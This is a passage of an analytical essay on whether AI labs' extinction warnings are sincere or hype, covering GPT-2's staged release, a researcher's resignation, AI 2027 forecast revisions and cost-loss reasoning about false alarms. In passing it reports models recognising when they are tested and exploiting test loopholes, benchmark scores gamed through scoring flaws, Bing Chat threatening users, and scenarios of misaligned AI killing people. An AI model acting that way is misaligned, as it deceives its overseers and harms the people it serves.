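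It is also unclear how much the warnings distract from documented problems. After Coxon resigned, Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) that security experts thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. In that case, an extinction warning led a magazine to cover documented problems. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply to fellow left-wingers, Leigh Phillips wanted unions and governments to confront the dangers together and objected to critics who demonised whistleblowers as "tech bros".

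### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a precedent. In their account, OpenAI announced in February 2019 that the language model was too dangerous to release. Other groups soon reproduced it, OpenAI released the full model nine months later, and little followed except publicity for OpenAI.

In 2019 OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, and its *Better language models and their implications* gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. The famous phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear there. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the company to publish the full model, attributed the phrase to the media coverage. GPT-2 had been trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and on familiar subjects it could continue a passage plausibly about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading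 news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

OpenAI called its decision about releasing GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations released such a model at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. So the fact that others reproduced GPT-2 doesn't refute anything OpenAI had said.

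The sceptics still had grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's announcement reported record scores on several tests and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern discussed accusations that the company was trying to generate hype, but admitted being "pretty shocked" by the quality of GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement, so the sceptics have been hearing warnings from some of the same people for more than seven years.

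In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Sceptics usually omit that none had yet publicly released a full-size copy, and that some had adopted OpenAI's policy of releasing models in stages. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. By the time OpenAI released the full model, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

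OpenAI's warning looks mostly like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, and OpenAI provided much of the evidence for that. It has held up better as a warning about language models in general. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the models' writing became more reliable and coherent, and people have since used GPT-2's successors for spam, phishing and propaganda.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

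Coxon was 27 and had spent three years in pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

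He also anticipated the marketing charge, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible but expressed fear in private. If he is right, this counts against the sales-talk view, because a company that used fear as advertising would make its most frightening claims in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems' aims match human ones, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building, according to the technology blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

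Two days after the resignation, Gary Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), a reply to Coxon and the television presenter who had interviewed him. Marcus distinguished between what Coxon was in a position to know and what he was not. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could testify to how people there think, and Hubinger and OpenAI's chief scientist had since said similar things. Marcus accepted that at least some companies really believe in the danger, and found it terrifying that so many people had talked themselves into building the technology anyway. He also defended Coxon against critics who had called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative.

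Marcus thought that Coxon had no special expertise on extinction, because training language models does not teach anyone how wars work. He had never seen a sophisticated account of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every human. He also thought that a decade of doom talk had mainly made the AI companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. Marcus rejected the extinction forecast but still treated Coxon as an honest and useful witness.

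Marcus's division is sensible but a little too sharp. Insiders see models before the public does, so their beliefs are also some evidence about the models. How much depends on where the beliefs came from. Researchers who became frightened by what they saw in tests are telling outsiders something new. But Seymour traces the fears to ideas that were already circulating when OpenAI began in 2015, and people who hold those ideas are probably more likely to join a company like Anthropic. If so, worry shared by a hundred employees is much weaker evidence than the same worry from a hundred independent witnesses. This seems a better reason to discount sincere insiders than anything about share prices.

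### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can hold them to it. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two friends arrange where to meet. It is much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the message is true. A "costly signal" is an act that would not benefit the sender if the message were false, so it is better evidence than words alone.

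Resigning is the usual example. Let *k* be what a researcher loses by resigning, *b* what the publicity is worth to him, and *v* what he would pay to stop contributing to something he considers a catastrophe. A cynic has no such scruple, so he resigns only if *b* is greater than *k*. A believer resigns if *b* + *v* is greater than *k*. The resignation therefore separates believers from cynics only when

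*b* < *k* < *b* + *v*

Suppose an employee who resigns to warn about AI gives up $2 million in pay and shares and gains publicity worth $500,000 (both figures are invented). A cynic would lose $1.5 million by resigning, so he would stay. A believer would resign if following his conscience were worth more than that to him. If the publicity were worth $3 million, both would resign, and nobody could tell from the resignation which of them believed the warning.

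Because Coxon left the industry, his resignation is stronger evidence that he was sincere than a move to a rival company would have been. His fame weakens that evidence somewhat, and if he kept shares in Anthropic, he would still gain from a successful offering. On balance, the resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. It is hardly evidence that he was right, because someone who sincerely held a mistaken view would give up just as much by resigning.

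Hubinger kept his job, and how much he risked by speaking is debatable. Stanciuc described his statement as unprompted, but Seymour described it as officially sanctioned. If Anthropic did approve it, the company took the risk instead. The claim that AI might kill everyone may flatter a company that makes AI, but an admission that the company has no plan to prevent this does not, especially when its reputation depends on safety. A rival, a regulator or a customer could quote that admission against it.

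Delaying a release costs a company more when it has a product to sell. OpenAI was not yet selling language models in 2019, so it gave up little by holding GPT-2 back. Anthropic gave up more when it kept Claude Mythos from general release in April 2026, because customers would have paid for it. However, a short delay can also make a product more desirable. Publishing its own failures also harms a company, but more so when a model has invented legal cases than when it has outwitted its testers.

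Warnings can also create legal risk for an AI company. Someone suing the company over the danger of its models could quote its leaders' own warnings against it, so a company lawyer who cared only about winning would tell executives to stop giving them. Warning the public despite this risk is some evidence of an executive's sincerity, but only if he knew about the risk.

### Companies that deny the danger

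Several of the largest companies selling AI have played down its dangers, which they would have little reason to do if talk of extinction helped sell it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. The venture capital firm a16z, a major investor in AI, complained that "hysterical fear and paranoia" had filled the public conversation. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

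A defender of the sales-talk view could answer that these firms already had profitable businesses and mainly wanted governments to leave them alone. The warnings have come mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk, and at least the first two depended on investors who would pay for an extraordinary future. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the general claim that predicting doom is good marketing for AI to a claim about a few companies at a particular stage of their growth.

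Sam Altman does not fit even the narrower claim very well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a famous product and a great deal of capital to raise, he said he did not think we would all go extinct. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction at all. If he had been using fear to raise money, his warnings should have grown stronger over that period. But by the summer of 2025 he was comparing GPT-5 to the Manhattan Project, so his record does not clearly support either side.

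The early date is also evidence against the claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) that extinction by AI is a story the industry itself has imposed. Seymour's account starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gives fear of the technology as part of the reason for founding OpenAI. The companies have certainly spread the idea, but some of them exist because their founders already believed it.

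### Motive and truth

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a warning less weight. At worst it makes the warning worthless, but a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. If a burglar alarm salesman says break-ins are rising, a sceptical householder should check the police figures rather than assume the house is safe.

Seymour also makes an argument about the danger itself, which doesn't depend on anyone's financial motives. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's goals are describing regularities in its output, but the extinction story treats these descriptions as real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, the story fails even when Coxon tells it sincerely.

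The argument has a gap, though. Seymour accepts that researchers may talk of a model's goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well in a range of tests. A chess program has no desire to win, but it beats most people who play it, and the best way to predict its moves is to treat it as though it wanted to win. Whether an AI system could do serious harm depends on how consistently it behaves as if it had a harmful goal and on what it can do to pursue one. Researchers can test both, and neither depends on whether the goal is "real".

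Anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interests should discount reassurance for the same reason. Amodei's warnings may benefit Anthropic, but Huang and a16z benefit just as much from reassuring people. Huang sells the chips on which most companies train their models, and a16z invests in AI start-ups that strict safety laws could slow down.

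## The view that hype makes strategists change course too early

AI announcements can also persuade people too easily. Safety researchers, the foundations that fund them and the officials who consult them follow the announcements more closely than almost anyone else. If they reorganise their work around a claim that later proves exaggerated, they have made a premature pivot, a change of strategy based on evidence too weak to justify the disruption.

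### The complaint about credulous readers

An April 2026 forum post, "Against credulous AI hype", accused effective altruists of this kind of credulity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and it supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety research. The post says people in the movement repeat AI companies' claims with almost no analysis, most recently about Claude Mythos Preview. Because a new model costs billions of dollars and may attract billions more, the post treats its accompanying documents as advertising for customers and investors. It argues that the documents may be accurate, but that readers shouldn't expect a company to give a balanced account of a product it is selling.

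The author also distrusts benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. Psychologists validate a test by checking that it measures the ability they care about, but few designers of AI benchmarks do this. Answers also leak into the text companies use to train later models, and even without a leak, the training problems may closely resemble the test. One analysis found that models could beat people on a standard set of questions about X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Another showed that it was possible to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task, usually by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

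The author's last complaint in the post is that people don't read negative results. Many studies have found that language models rely on superficial patterns, which fail when the question changes, and that a model's written reasoning may not match how it computed its answer. The author thought these might be fundamental limits, and concluded that predicting a superintelligent takeover from recent trends requires large extra assumptions.

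One reader replied that the post's author was holding optimistic claims about AI progress to a stricter standard than sceptical ones. The reader argued that companies do not usually advertise by publishing long accounts of their product's faults, and that Anthropic had admitted errors outsiders would have struggled to find. Few people in the movement still relied on raw benchmark scores, and METR, whose measurements many of them trusted most, had warned that its tests were becoming too easy. Prominent researchers had been confidently announcing the limits of language models for years, with little success. The reader also complained that the author had not said what evidence would change their mind.

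The reply is right that the post applies a double standard. To show that negative results matter, the post cites a test on which Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than before, but that test is a benchmark too. Dismissing high scores because nobody validated the test means dismissing low ones too. Benchmark scores, high or low, are still a poor basis for large decisions. Some other evidence, such as a proof that nobody had found before, avoids the problem because the model cannot have memorised it.

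### Why forecasts may run early

Jessica Taylor had raised a related suspicion in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". ("Timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive.) Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. She described an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying they would help others build it sooner. Outsiders cannot check such a claim. She also argued that forecasts are skewed early because projects that promise results soon are easier to fund. She cited the Human Brain Project, whose founder said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union funded the project, but it did not produce the simulated brain.

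Taylor's argument gives a good reason to expect forecasts to be too early on average, but it cannot show that a particular forecast is wrong. The twenty-year forecast she found suspicious ends in 2039, which looks reasonable after the progress of 2026, and possibly too late.

The forum post *AGI Hype* applies the same suspicion to government. It compares policies aimed at AGI with policies aimed at "narrow" AI, meaning tools for well-defined tasks. If AGI does not arrive, policies aimed at AGI leave companies free to profit from narrow AI under loose rules, while policies aimed at narrow AI restrain them. If AGI does arrive, the effect on companies is unclear under either kind of policy. By this reasoning, companies do best when governments worry about AGI.

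This reasoning covers only the companies' interests. For the public, the worst of the four outcomes may be that AGI arrives when governments have prepared only for narrow AI, which the post's author expects would catch societies by surprise. A commenter asked what someone who really believed AGI was imminent should do with the argument. The author answered that such a person should still not rely on Sam Altman's word, but should review research from across the field and divide effort among short-term, medium-term and long-term risks. The author accepted that this review might find AGI extremely likely. The advice about whom to consult is sensible, but the author did not specify how much effort each risk should get.

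Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* relied on a survey of 475 researchers to warn that the public suffers when policymakers "buy the hype". *AGI Hype* cites a 2025 survey in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher who expected somebody to invent a better approach the following year could have given the same answer, so the figure is weak evidence of when respondents expected AGI.

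### What a premature pivot costs

For a research group, changing course usually means giving up slow work for fast work. Suppose a team is two years into a five-year study of how to detect a neural network's aims from its internal workings. A company announces a breakthrough, the team decides it has only two years left, and everyone starts writing safety tests for the next model. If the breakthrough turns out to be minor, the team cannot simply resume the study, because some of its specialists will have left and the funder will have moved on. The field loses more when many groups react to the same announcement, because they all abandon the long-term questions and then duplicate one another's short-term work.

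A funder that expects AGI soon has a reason to spend quickly, because money may be useless after the decisive years. Individuals can reason the same way. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes a February 2024 remark by Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, that he expected to need some money within three years because there would be about a 50% chance of AGI by then. If a foundation spends all its reserves for the same reason and the decisive years are still ahead in 2030, it will have nothing left to give when its grants would do the most good.

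A minister who pushes an emergency law through parliament may use up the political support needed for a second attempt, which was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear about the alarm of 2023. The law may also be designed for the wrong kind of system. For example, a rule that singles out dangerous models by the amount of computation in their initial training, which seemed natural in 2023, would miss improvements made in post-training. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from that stage. Preparing for AGI may also draw officials away from present harms, as AlgorithmWatch complains in its *Position Paper*.

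In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, Lawson (2026) believes the American government worried about the wrong technologies in the 1990s, and that its fears of cyberterrorism and biological weapons distracted it from Islamist terrorism. Lawson, who catalogued such threats as an intern in 1999, thinks officials imagined too much. The official commission on the September 2001 attacks instead blamed a "failure of imagination", a phrase that people who warn about AI now often repeat. Officials were preoccupied with these threats even though the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to use anthrax and failed, and the "electronic Pearl Harbor" that one writer predicted in 1991 had not happened.

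Lawson has good evidence of what officials were worrying about, but it is much harder to show that they would have stopped the hijackers if they had worried less about anthrax. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers already use AI in real cyberattacks.

### Whether o3 changed anyone's plans

OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 is a natural case to check for premature changes in strategy, because the results were far better than those of earlier models and the public could not yet use it. AI Futures Project later published a forecasting record that covers the relevant months, but it includes only two people's forecasts.

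That December, Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, moved his median date for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, from 2035 to 2032. He cited early results from his own forecasting model and higher scores than he had expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, although the change looks like a reaction to o3. By November 2025 he had returned to 2035. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 in January 2025, after the o3 announcement, then moved it to 2028 in February. His reasons included a slowdown in pretraining and Lifland's work on the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing useful work.

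So one of them reversed a change that he did not attribute to o3, and the other moved in the opposite direction from the hype. Changing a forecast is also different from changing a plan. Hardly any public records show an organisation closing a programme or redirecting its grants because of one announcement and later reversing that decision. This is weak evidence that such pivots are rare, because groups seldom publish their reasons for dropping a project, and people who changed career in a panic have little reason to say so. But those who worry about premature pivots have not shown that such pivots are common.

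### The date in the title of *AI 2027*

The best-documented dispute about acting on early dates concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the company slows down and keeps control of its systems, while in the other it races against China and the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

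The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its writers thought most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI, but most people would take the title as a prediction that it would arrive then. A forecaster could give 2027 an 18% chance, more than any other year, while giving 17% to all earlier years together and 65% to all later ones. 2027 would be her most likely year, yet she would think AGI almost twice as likely to come after 2027 as by the end of it. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by one of the scenario's writers, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but far fewer people will have seen that than the scenario's title.

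The team kept the 2027 date partly for practical reasons. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that they began drafting in early 2024, when 2027 was still Kokotajlo's median. His median moved later while they were writing, but shifting the events of such a detailed story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Lifland thought the title had made readers focus on dates more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 was not the authors' median.

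In an online discussion, a longtime critic of timeline forecasts accused the team of "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". The critic argued that the team would get the attention, while more careful people would share the loss of trust if the year passed quietly. Safety advocates complain of the same damage to their credibility when AI companies overclaim. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before the launch. He initially recalled arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but then found the team's old survey, which showed that his top two choices had both contained "2027". He conceded that only his third choice would have been better.

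Another participant thought the title hardly mattered. If AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the date against the authors, and if it isn't, the title "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism. The argument is persuasive for those two extremes, but less so if AI is advancing fast and has not taken over research, because opponents could then use the date to dismiss a warning that was mostly right.

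### How the authors' dates moved

The two forecasters define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later since the drafting began.

| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
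| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025, critics helped cause the move to later dates. Two of them, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, found faults in the team's forecasting model. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of their criticisms and corrected the model, but rejected titotal's view that such forecasting had little value. His median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

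The following January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters had moved their date for AI that can program on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s, and now gave 2034 for superintelligence. AI Futures Project objected that articles like this one compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, and attributed some of Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Readers of the headlines might have thought the forecast had slipped by seven years, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped by about two and a half. The objection was fair, but the forecast's title had made the mistake easy by naming a single year.

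In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept to a fast trend on METR's tests, and Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. It also specified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which had previously been unclear, so the earlier and later numbers are not perfectly comparable.

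The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

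The authors named METR's report as the biggest influence on this change, but METR's estimate was rough, and it would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which would have been unremarkable. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they admitted that the modelling might contain errors. Their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", again sounds more certain than their numbers justify.

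Strategists can therefore change course too early in either direction. A group that took the revisions of late 2025 as a reason to start a slow ten-year programme would have had reason to regret it within a year. Forecasters were right to revise their dates as the evidence changed, but dates that shift by four years and back in about eighteen months are a poor basis for any decision that is hard to undo.

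### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote at the request of governments, called this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act before the evidence is in may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden leap in capability may leave society unprepared, or even make it too late to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took the dilemma as part of its starting point. In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe the danger of acting early as "entrenching ineffective interventions". The new wording is useful because a bad rule does much more harm if nobody can get rid of it.

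Some researchers would resolve the dilemma by requiring strong evidence before major policy commitments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for the risk from AGI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote in 2024 that any "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses.

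Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that evidence does not automatically accumulate while officials wait. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it was lost. And industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

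Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. The two groups also agree on more than the tone suggests. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and the seventeen had called for incident reporting and a registry. Governments could adopt either proposal without taking a position on when AGI will arrive.

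Waiting may also fail to settle the matter, because conclusive tests might never come. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

### Cheap steps first

The middle answer is to take cheap and reversible steps on weak evidence and to keep costly ones for evidence that others have confirmed. The earlier rule for moving or staying put supports this, with one change. If better evidence will arrive in a few months, waiting for it risks only *w*, the extra loss from acting late, and not the whole loss from ignoring a real danger. With *c* as the loss from taking a step for nothing and *p* as the probability that the danger is real, it is better to act now only if

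*p* > *c* / (*c* + *w*)

Suppose a research group is considering closing its five-year study because of an AI announcement. Using invented figures, closing it needlessly would lose 40 units of value, while closing it a few months late would lose 10 if the danger is real. The group should then close the study now only if the danger is more than 80% likely. Lending two people for a month to check the announcement might waste only 1 unit if the danger isn't real. If delaying the check would also lose 10 when the danger is real, the check is worthwhile at any probability above about 9%. In the earlier example, an announcement from a company that hypes most of its models raised the estimate to only 14%, which is enough to justify the check but far too low to justify closing the study.

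The rule depends heavily on *w*. If the danger could arrive before the better evidence does, waiting might lose the group 360 units instead of 10, and it should act at any probability above 10%. This is why people who expect a sudden take-off are willing to make large changes on weak evidence, while people who expect gradual progress consider such changes reckless. The two groups may agree about the latest announcement and disagree only about how much time there will be to correct a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*, but the group needs much less confidence in an estimate of *p* to take a step that would lose little if it proved unnecessary.

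A funder can offer one-year grants and keep a reserve. A government can require companies to report incidents before it decides which models to restrict, and can give new rules an expiry date. Several companies did something similar in 2025. They could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards, which they could relax if the fear proved unfounded. It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify the next step. The *International AI Safety Report* describes frameworks in which new evidence of risk triggers specific measures. People are less likely to change these triggers in response to an exciting announcement if they chose them during a calm period.

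Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. A temporary rule is harder to drop once officials are administering it and companies have paid to comply, and a researcher who spends a year on urgent work may find that the field has moved on from the old problem. Triggers also work badly if they rely on poor tests.

The November forecast is a hard case for this approach because Lifland and colleagues used it to call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of the most advanced AI development, followed by an international agreement. A pause would be a very expensive mistake if METR's estimate turned out to be too high, and repeating the estimate at other companies would cost little by comparison. Lifland and colleagues answer that *w* is enormous, because a misaligned AI researcher might already be building its successors by the time the confirmation came. If they are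 right about that, even a fairly small chance that their dates are right would justify a pause. If progress stays slow enough for people to notice trouble and stop, getting the second estimate first would make more sense.

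## The view that too few warnings are given

If a small chance of disaster can justify an expensive precaution, it can also justify a warning that will probably be wrong. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, thinks people overlook this. In her essay "How much should the ideal person cry wolf?", she argues that a good lookout raises quite a few false alarms for every wolf that comes. She suspects that people who see real risks from AI are keeping quiet for fear of raising even one false alarm.

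Grace does not defend the boy in Aesop's fable, who was lying. But people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. Several people had asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over an early GPT model. She knew of no case, and thinks she probably hurried to say so. She now believes such reassurance does harm, because it concedes that a single false alarm would have been shameful. People who think they have only one chance to raise the alarm will save it for a danger nobody could deny.

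The forum essay "Are AI safetyists crying wolf?" found almost no failed predictions of catastrophe and presented this in the advocates' defence. By Grace's reasoning, the same finding could also be a criticism, because people who warn of unlikely disasters early enough to be useful should raise some false alarms. Having raised almost none may mean that the advocates warned too rarely.

It is hard to measure how many warnings people hold back. Jacob Coxon's claim that senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private is some evidence that they do hold warnings back. Companies may do this less than people assume. In a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025, many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, because high scores would attract scrutiny. The median forecast for the best score was 62%, and the result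 was 82%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters had overestimated the companies' reluctance. An employee who has a suspicion but no test result is in a weaker position than a company, and probably has more to fear from being wrong.

### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

A parable on an online forum retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf with an honest boy, who warns that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he gives the same warning and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. The villagers had mistaken a 5% chance for a claim that a wolf was there. The boy's warning meant that there was probably no wolf, so finding none was no evidence that he had been wrong.

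A villager can work out how much a quiet night should count against the boy. Suppose she cannot decide whether to believe the boy, who puts the chance of a wolf at 5% each time he shouts, or his sister, who puts it at 1% on the same occasions.

| Warnings so far, all followed by nothing | Belief that the boy is right and not his sister |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 60 | 8% |

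One false alarm is only weak evidence against the boy's probability estimate, but sixty in a row are strong evidence that it is too high. Giving a low probability therefore protects him from criticism for some false alarms, but not for an unlimited number. Grace also sees this problem, and does not want to give alarmists an excuse that works however many false alarms they raise.

The wolf in the parable comes sooner than the boy's odds would suggest. If his 5% is right, the chance of a wolf within three warnings is only 14%, and the villagers will run out for nothing an average of nineteen times for each wolf they meet. The author also gives SARS and H1N1 flu as examples of outbreaks that might have become pandemics but did not, which left people too relaxed when COVID-19 came. H1N1 did become a pandemic in 2009, though a milder one than officials had feared. The mistake shows how easily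 people remember a warning as false when the danger arrives in a mild form.

Most warnings about AI concern the same future event, the arrival of a system much more capable than today's. When a new model does no harm, that counts against anyone who expected harm from that model, but only slightly against someone who was worried about a later one. A long run of harmless releases is therefore weaker evidence against the warnings than it appears. It also means that the people giving the warnings can go a very long time without anyone finding out whether they are right.

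### When a warning is worth acting on

Let *C* be the cost of responding to a warning, *L* the loss if the wolf comes and nobody responds, and *p* the probability of a wolf. Villagers who respond pay *C* whether or not there is a wolf. Villagers who stay at home pay nothing if there is no wolf and *L* if there is one, so their expected loss is *p* × *L*. Responding is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or

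*p* > *C* / *L*

This is another form of the earlier rule for changing course or staying put. Someone who wrongly stays at home loses *L* but avoids the cost of responding, *C*, so the extra harm of that error, *M*, is *L* − *C*. Substituting this into *C* / (*C* + *M*) gives *C* / *L*.

Meteorologists have long used this "cost-loss ratio" to decide when a forecast is worth acting on. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applied it to the fable. Responding to a warning costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600 at $200 each. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his warnings could be false alarms. The villagers in the parable also stood to lose their lives, so they should have responded even to a 5% warning.

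Grace supposes that the carnage would be a hundred times worse than the trouble of responding, which makes the threshold 1%. If the villagers respond to a hundred warnings of that strength, their total trouble is 100 × *C*, which equals the harm from the one attack they prevent. They should therefore accept at most ninety-nine false alarms for each real wolf, and they come out ahead with any fewer.

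The calculation assumes that responding prevents the whole loss. If responding saves only half the flock, the threshold doubles to 2% and the limit falls to 49 false alarms. This matters for AI because an official warned that a system may be dangerous often has no response known to work.

The rule also leads to odd conclusions when the possible loss is enormous. Someone who values the survival of humanity at a billion times the cost of a precaution should take it even if the chance of extinction is one in a billion, and people could claim a chance that high for almost any story about AI. One of Grace's readers complained that people do the opposite, refusing to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure of it. Most of the dispute about AI concerns probabilities well between these extremes, where the rule is more helpful.

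### The neighbours who have to come running

The best objection to Grace's argument came from a reader who pointed out that the shepherd and his neighbours face different ratios. The shepherd's may be 1 to 100, but the neighbours leave their own work to protect someone else's sheep, so theirs might be only 1 to 10. A twentieth false alarm can still be worthwhile for the shepherd when it is no longer worthwhile for the neighbours to respond. They then stay at home for the twenty-first warning, even if there is a wolf.

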